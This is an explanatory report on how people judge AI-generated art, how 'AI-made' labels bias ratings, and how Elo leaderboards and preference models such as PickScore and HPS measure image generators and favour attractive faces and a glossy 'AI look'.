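Style strongly affected people's answers, even though Alexander had warned them not to judge by it and each style contained a nearly even mix of human and AI work. If the mix had been exactly even, they would have called 75% of the nineteenth-century pictures human-made, compared with 31% of the digital art. The only human-made Impressionist picture, a Gauguin, was also the only Impressionist picture they judged to be AI-made.

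Alexander also left out AI pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and most of those in the familiar style of OpenAI's DALL-E. The 60% figure therefore applies to carefully chosen images, and people would probably do better on typical output.

Professional artists averaged 66%. One digital artist who tried an early version objected to a ruined gateway that Alexander liked, saying that its ornaments resembled nothing and its arches trailed off. Anyone can check these details, but a viewer could notice them all and still like the picture.

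Newer tests give similar scores. Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, showed 356 people six pairs, each with a human painting and a version made by Stable Diffusion 3.5. People picked out the AI version 54.9% of the time. In two of the pairs, 60% and 67% mistook the human painting for the AI one, so the near-chance average hid strong agreement on the wrong answer. Scores did not rise steadily with art education. Of the three education groups, only the one with some background in art did significantly better than chance. With just six pairs, a different choice of paintings could easily change these results.

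### Liking a picture and identifying its maker

In Alexander's test, the two most popular pictures were AI-made, as were six of the top ten. Chen and colleagues counted each person's favourite and found a smaller advantage for AI works, which made up 55.6% of favourites, compared with 52.2% of the other pictures the same people judged.

In Alexander's test, people who loathed AI art leaned slightly towards human art when they didn't know which pictures were which. Only 47% of their favourites were AI-made, compared with 52% of all the pictures in the test. Alexander reported that this group preferred AI art, but he based this on the pictures they chose most often. In Chen and colleagues' sample, however, 37% of the people with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a human had made it.

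People tended to think that a human had made the pictures they liked. They judged their own favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. Liking a picture made people more accurate about human works and less accurate about AI works, by about 21 percentage points in each case. In signal detection terms, it mainly changed their response bias and had little effect on their sensitivity.

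This could happen because people enjoy a work more when they believe a human made it, or because they take their enjoyment as a sign of a human maker. Alexander asked people for their favourite picture last, so they may have chosen among pictures they had already judged to be human-made. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing the author. For each extra point on a seven-point scale, the chance of answering "human" was 11.5 percentage points higher, so the pattern doesn't depend on judging the source first.

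In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) paired 50 lesser-known works by famous painters with pictures in similar styles from DALL·E 2. One group of 127 people chose the picture they liked more in each pair, and tended to choose the generated one. A separate group of 137 people tried to identify the generated picture and did better than chance. Generated pictures that more people preferred also tended to be easier to identify (a correlation of 0.42).

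This need not contradict the finding that people think humans made their favourites, because van Hees and colleagues compared pictures with one another, while Chen and colleagues compared different people's answers about the same picture. Bright, tidy scenery might make a picture both more popular and easier to recognise as generated, and the people who like that picture most might still be the most likely to think a human painted it.

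The preference for generated pictures is also limited evidence. The images were only 200 pixels wide, which hides brushwork and small faults, and the researchers avoided the painters' famous works.

Critics can accept that people have these preferences but deny that they show the pictures are good. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz reports the writer Max Read's argument that it is no surprise people like AI pictures, because most people have bad taste and like kitsch. A larger poll could not refute this, because Read already accepts that the pictures are popular. But he needs a standard other than popularity to show that most people's taste is bad.

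### What the label "AI-made" does to a rating

Experimenters can test whether a belief about the maker changes how much people like a picture by showing the same picture with different labels. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, used only images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image. They first selected 94 paintings that people did not identify as generated significantly more often than chance. In the first experiment, 65 people saw 20 pairs of these paintings, with one in each pair labelled human-created and the other AI-generated. Other participants saw the same pictures with the labels swapped. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.29 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label.

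In a second experiment, some people saw each painting for half a second while remembering a four-digit number. The label changed their ratings by only 0.11. It changed ratings by 0.45 among others, who looked for at least five seconds and thought about the painting's meaning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly during reflection. But they had told the second group to consider the "intended creative meaning", which may have drawn attention to the supposed lack of an artist. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the increase came from having time to think.

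In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated 28 randomly labelled images, and the AI label lowered their estimates of price and skill the most. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that the label's effect was much weaker when people did not have to compare human and AI work directly. It also found that people rated pictures with a human label as more creative if they had seen others labelled as AI-made. Some of the gap in such experiments may therefore come from people raising their ratings of human work, not only lowering their ratings of AI work.

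De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many such experiments. The AI label had a small negative effect on emotional responses and liking, and a moderate one on judgements of meaning. It also slightly affected how people perceived basic features such as colour. The effect varied widely in size between studies. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive*, reports that the effect was stronger among older participants and in online experiments.

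### Has generated art improved?

Label effects make it harder to show that generated art has improved. If a researcher showed Wang and colleagues' paintings with the AI label one year and the human label the next, the rating would rise from 4.87 to 5.29, although the images were identical. Ratings of labelled AI art could also rise over the years because people had become less hostile to AI. Researchers can therefore reliably compare old and new ratings only if the labels and the viewers' attitudes have stayed the same.

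Removing the labels helps, but viewers will still guess which pictures are AI-made. Suppose the share who think a generator's pictures are AI-made falls from 60% to 40% because the new pictures imitate human painting better. If that belief lowers a rating by 0.42 points, as a label does, the average rating will rise by 0.2 × 0.42, or about 0.08 points, even if the pictures are no more attractive in any other way. A technical advance would then look like a small gain in beauty, though the effect is too small to explain a rise of a whole point.

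A better experiment would mix old and new generated pictures in one session and label a random half of each group as human-made. If the label affects both groups equally, it won't change the difference between their average ratings. The researcher can check whether it does by comparing the pictures labeled human-made with the rest in each group. A higher average for the new pictures would then show that these viewers like them more, though not that they are better art.

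## Preference leaderboards and models trained on votes

Public leaderboards avoid most of the problems caused by labels. A visitor to Arena types a prompt, sees two images from unnamed models and picks one. Both images are AI-made, so a prejudice against AI art gives neither an advantage. The site has collected millions of these votes and uses a formula to turn them into a single score for each model.

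### How votes become a ranking

Leaderboards commonly use a version of the Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that A wins a vote is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A model's expected share of votes against an opponent depends only on the gap between their ratings. It is expected to win 50% of votes against an equally rated opponent, 64% with a lead of 100 points and 91% with a lead of 400.

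In the simplest version, each vote changes A's rating by $K(S - P)$, where $S$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. Suppose both models start at 1,500 and $K$ is 64. A wins the first vote and rises to 1,532, while B falls to 1,468. The formula now gives A a 59% chance of winning the second vote. If A loses it, A drops by 38 points, more than it gained, because the loss was less expected than the win. After many votes, the ratings fluctuate around values that match the results. A leaderboard can also fit all the ratings to all the votes at once, so the order of the votes makes no difference.

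A rating summarises results against every opponent, so it may not describe any one pairing well. Rebules (2026), in *Best AI Image Models 2026*, reports a test by the image company Everypixel in which 13 production professionals compared leading models. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked above real photographs overall, but had no statistically clear advantage when people compared the two directly.

On 5 June 2026, Arena's overall text-to-image board had about 5.4 million votes on 70 models. A model from OpenAI led by 112 points, which means it would win about 66% of votes against the runner-up, a model from Reve. It would win 94% against the model in last place.

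By November the leading models' scores were much closer. In the Art category on 29 November, Arena scored GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst at 1,422 and GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst at 1,418, a gap at which the higher-rated model would be expected to win 50.6% of votes between the two. Eight days earlier, GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst had led by one point in the category for 3D images. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site, advises readers to treat gaps within the margin of error as ties.

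### How a ranking can change when the models do not

Suppose model A makes saturated images and model B makes muted ones, but they are otherwise equally good. If 60% of voters prefer saturated images, A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 points. If only 40% of voters prefer them a year later, B leads by 70 points, although neither model has changed.

That swing of about 141 points is larger than the 127 points between first and tenth place in Arena's Art category in late November. The new order would be the same if tastes had not changed and the developer had fixed B's badly drawn hands, so a ranking of votes cannot distinguish a change in taste from a technical improvement.

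Something of this kind may have happened on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Around June 2026, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 had a rating of 1265 and Google's Nano Banana 2 had 1255. On a later version of the board, they had 1020 and 1124. All the ratings had fallen, probably because the site changed its scale; it now fixes one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1000. But a change of scale can't explain why HiDream's model went from 10 points ahead of Nano Banana 2 to 104 points behind. By the Elo formula, its chance of beating Nano Banana 2 fell from 51% to 35%.

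The published ratings don't show why. HiDream's model was new in June, so its first rating may have been based on few votes. The voters, the prompts or the way the site counts votes may also have changed, or a developer may have altered a model without renaming it.

### Training a network to predict votes

A leaderboard can rate a generator only after people have voted on its images. A preference model can score an image that nobody has voted on. It takes an image and its prompt and outputs a number, $s$. During training it sees pairs in which people chose one image and rejected the other, and the usual method treats the difference between their scores as a prediction of the vote:

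$$P(\text{chosen image wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

This is the Elo formula on a different scale, where a difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Training penalises the network by $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted chance of the choice people made. If the chosen image scores 2 and the rejected one 1, $P$ is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If people had chosen the other image, the penalty would be 1.31 and training would push the scores much harder in the opposite direction. When people rank four images, each ranking supplies six pairs.

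What the scores mean depends on what the voters were answering. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, compares the instructions behind the best-known preference models:

| Collection of votes | Preference models trained on it | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | PickScore | Click the image they personally preferred |
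| HPD | HPSv2.1, HPSv3 | Rank four images by aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt and image quality |
| ImageRewardDB | ImageReward | Rank four images by match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |

None of these instructions includes judging which image could pass for a photograph. ImageRewardDB's come closest because they include fidelity, a broader quality than photorealism. HPD's annotators weigh three qualities but record a single ranking, so a network trained on those rankings can't recover how much each quality counted.

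The network also learns a single score for each image, which is the same for every viewer. If 70% of voters prefer a glossy portrait to a plain snapshot, training gives the portrait a score about 0.85 higher, which correctly predicts the votes. But a developer who then trains a generator to get the highest score will push it towards glossy portraits for everyone, including the 30% who preferred the snapshot. Many training methods limit how far the generator can move from its starting point, which weakens this effect without changing its direction.

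### The study of attractive faces

To find out whether people judge an image by the person in it, Mannering and colleagues recruited 51 participants online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. Half the faces were photographs of celebrities, and the others came from a generator trained on the same collection of photographs, but the researchers described them all as AI-generated. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, everyone rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face looked, on scales from 0 to 100.

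The main analysis used only the two photographs in each set, so faults in the generated faces could not affect the result. For each participant, the researchers calculated how much more attractive the higher-ranked photograph was, on average, than the lower-ranked one. People told to judge fidelity favoured the faces they found more attractive (p = 0.0018), as did those told to follow their aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect. Trustworthy-looking faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference.

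The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction, with a one-sided p-value of 0.028, but a two-sided test would give about 0.056. The evidence that attractiveness matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the instruction's wording does.

The main result has two other possible explanations. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have given higher ratings to the faces they had placed first. Good lighting can also make a photograph technically better and its subject more attractive, so participants who preferred a well-lit photograph may not have confused beauty with quality. Mannering and colleagues assume that the photographs were of comparable fidelity. They confirmed that none was labelled blurry in the collection, but the photographs could still have differed in subtler ways.

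The researchers then simulated a leaderboard with two competitors, photographs and generated faces. In one version, they chose the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set, and in the other they did the reverse. They ran each version 10,000 times with the participants' choices in a random order:

| Version | Attractiveness, photographs | Attractiveness, generated | Elo, photographs | Elo, generated |
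|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive generated faces | 34.1 | 67.9 | 1438 | 1562 |
| Attractive photographs | 63.5 | 53.7 | 1506 | 1494 |

The attractive generated faces led the real photographs by about 124 points, roughly a 67% win rate. Among participants told to judge fidelity, the lead was still 117 points. Real photographs should win a contest of photorealism, so these rankings mostly measured something other than photorealism.

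In the reverse version, the photographs led by only 12 Elo points, a win rate of just under 52%, partly because the gap in attractiveness was 10 points instead of 34. If the Elo lead rose linearly with the attractiveness gap, each point of attractiveness would add about three Elo points, and generated faces would lead equally attractive photographs by about 19. Two results are too few to establish a linear relationship, but they are not evidence that being a real photograph helped. Under the fidelity instruction, the photographs in the reverse version trailed by three Elo points despite being more attractive.

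The published standard errors are only 0.6 points, but they describe how much the ratings varied when the computer reshuffled the same votes. Another 47 people could produce quite different figures. Mannering and colleagues also chose the pairings to make the effect visible, whereas many prompts on a real leaderboard contain no face. They describe the simulation as evidence that leaderboards are vulnerable, not as a measurement of how distorted they are.

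### Preference models have the same bias

If voters favour attractive faces, a network trained to predict their votes should give those faces higher scores. Mannering and colleagues took 100 celebrity photographs and used a program to strengthen or weaken one trait at a time, such as pale skin or bushy eyebrows, producing 16,000 edited images. They then measured how strongly each preference model's scores correlated with the strength of each edit. Of the 40 traits, attractiveness had the strongest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward, it came fourth (0.30).

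CLIP and an aesthetics predictor, neither trained on preference votes, did not show this pattern. Several of the preference models began as versions of CLIP, so the bias probably came from the votes. ImageReward's lower figure fits the idea that asking raters about fidelity reduces the bias, but ImageRewardDB differs from the other collections in more than its wording. Its raters also described each image and scored it numerically before ranking, which may have slowed them down.

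An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make the picture cleaner, so the researchers repeated the test on unedited photographs with HPSv3, which had some real images in its training data. The correlation between attractiveness and score was 0.35 in each of two collections, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

One pair of images shows how much this can distort scores. The researchers used Stable Diffusion v1.5, from 2022, to make an attractive face with misshapen irises and odd teeth. They then gave a blurred copy to GPT-Image-2, from 2026, and asked for an unattractive face, which came out with no obvious faults. All four preference models they list for this pair scored the older generator's face higher. By contrast, Elo ratings based on votes at Artificial Analysis imply that GPT-Image-2 would beat Stable Diffusion v1.5 about 98% of the time.

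### Training on the scores and the "AI look"

Developers use preference models to train generators as well as to compare them. Mannering and colleagues examined the documentation for the 18 downloadable models on Arena's board in August 2026 and found that at least ten had been trained on human preferences. Three had not, and the documentation for the other five was unclear.

The researchers tested what happens when images are optimized too strongly for a preference score. They prompted a generator called PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face", then repeatedly adjusted the random noise it started from to raise the HPSv2.1 score, which is supposed to reward images that match the prompt. This improved the score by producing the opposite of what the prompt asked for. The faces' average attractiveness, as estimated by another network on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

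In a related test with 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female during the procedure and only three changed from female to male, according to an automatic classifier. Most faces whose apparent age changed looked younger. When the researchers retrained two generators on preference scores, the faces again became more attractive, but some of the published examples also lost visible faults, so the training changed both the technical quality of the images and the taste they reflected.

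This is one possible source of the "AI look", the smooth, glossy style that people associate with generated images. Ye and colleagues, who developed RealGen to remove this look, describe overly smooth skin and an oily sheen on faces. They also report that HPSv2 favours red tones and PickScore favours purple ones. When they trained FLUX.1-dev on PickScore or HPSv2.1, its pictures became more cartoonish or artistic in style, and the portraits kept their oily texture.

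Other developers had already tried to remove the look. The makers of FLUX.1 Krea collected a large set of images chosen by hand and trained on those, a method that Ye and colleagues consider expensive and dependent on the taste of the people choosing. SRPO, a training method from 2025, also aims at more realistic images, although Ye and colleagues think its results are less attractive. The table compares both with FLUX.1-dev. GPT-5 judged the contests with photographs, and the last column comes from human votes on Artificial Analysis:

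| Generator | Wins against photographs | PickScore | HPSv2.1 | HPSv3 | Rating by votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 13% | 23.59 | 31.21 | 13.58 | 841 ± 7 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 38% | 23.77 | 30.75 | 12.50 | 844 ± 9 |
| SRPO | 41% | 23.55 | 29.66 | 12.43 | not listed |

FLUX.1 Krea beat photographs about three times as often as FLUX.1-dev did, yet voters rated the two models the same, within the margin of error. Both HPS models scored Krea lower than dev, and PickScore scored it only slightly higher. A developer who relied on votes or HPSv3 would have missed the progress.

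The comparison is imperfect because Ye and colleagues used captions of photographs as prompts, while a public leaderboard also includes requests for posters and cartoons, where a more photographic style may not help. Realism and preference scores can also rise together, as they did for RealGen without rewritten prompts, which had the highest HPSv3 score in the study.

The table also doesn't show that preference training gave FLUX.1-dev its glossy look. Mannering and colleagues could not tell from the documentation whether the model had received such training. Developers can produce a similar style by filtering the training images for attractiveness, as the makers of LLaDA-Image did.

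### What votes measure well

Leaderboards measure technical quality as well as taste. Rebules points out that weak models are easy to rank because they produce broken anatomy, gibberish text and four objects when the prompt asks for five. Almost everyone dislikes these faults, so votes detect them reliably. Microsoft AI reported a larger gain for MAI-Image-2.6 in text rendering (91 points) than overall (79 points), which is the pattern better spelling would produce.

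Changes in taste can explain small rating gaps more easily than large ones. If a change in taste cut the share of voters who prefer one model to another from 60% to 40%, the gap between the two would move by 141 points. A shift of that size could reorder most of a top ten, but it could not close the gap of more than 700 points between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and GPT Image 2. Votes are therefore good evidence of technical progress since 2022, but poor evidence of which of two leading models is technically better. Rebules observes that people stop agreeing once the obvious failures are gone, as you would expect if personal taste then accounts for more of the remaining differences.

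Arena has made its votes more informative by removing prompts that can't produce a fair comparison, such as requests for a video or a written résumé, which made up about 15% of the total. If votes on such prompts split evenly, a model that wins 70% of proper comparisons wins only 67% overall, and its lead shrinks from 147 points to 123. After the filtering, strong models moved up and weak ones moved down. The filter doesn't remove the influence of taste, however. If 70% of voters chose a model for the glossy skin in its images, the filtered ranking will reflect that preference more accurately.

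Arena's separate categories give more detail. In January 2026, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 ranked 13th overall but sixth for portraits. The categories only filter votes by type of prompt, though, so a Google model's 18-point lead in the photorealistic category in April still measures preference.

Statistical corrections can remove a known bias from a preference model. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score by

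$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where $A$ is the estimated attractiveness of the face. They chose the two constants to make the new score as independent of attractiveness as possible while changing it as little as possible. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 fell from 0.33 to 0.09. This works only for a bias that someone has already found and can measure. A taste for blurred backgrounds would need its own correction.

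A leaderboard could also track changes in taste by showing voters the same old image pairs every month, much as a fixed set of test images can reveal changes in how well viewers spot fakes. Hugging Face says that Artificial Analysis offers people a personal ranking after 30 votes. Thirty votes are too few to rank dozens of models reliably, but a site could pool the votes of people with similar tastes and publish a ranking for each group.

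### Asking about realism and beauty separately

The most direct remedy is to have people rate photorealism and aesthetics on separate scales. *Holistic Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Lee, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023), known as HEIM, did this early on, as part of an assessment of 26 models on 12 aspects.

No model came first on everything. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on photographs, were among the best for photorealism and also did well on aesthetics. But people gave the highest marks for aesthetics to Promptist, a system that rewrites prompts to get prettier pictures. A single vote covering both qualities would have hidden this difference.

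HEIM also had people rate real photographs, which averaged 4.48 out of 5 for photorealism, while no model scored above 3. Unlike Elo scores, these ratings show how far the generators of 2023 fell short of real photographs. Newer benchmarks often have separate ratings for other qualities. ImagenWorld, for example, has people rate relevance to the prompt, coherence and visible flaws, but an illustration can do well on all three without resembling a photograph.

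Even when raters are asked about photorealism and attractiveness separately, attractiveness can affect their judgments of photorealism. In a study by Mannering and colleagues, participants told to judge fidelity still favoured attractive faces, and they placed attractive generated faces above real photographs. A researcher can check for this by hiding photographs among the generated images, with a similar range of subjects and attractiveness in both groups. If the generated images score higher for photorealism than the photographs, either the generator exaggerates features that people take as signs of a photograph, or the raters are judging something other than photorealism.
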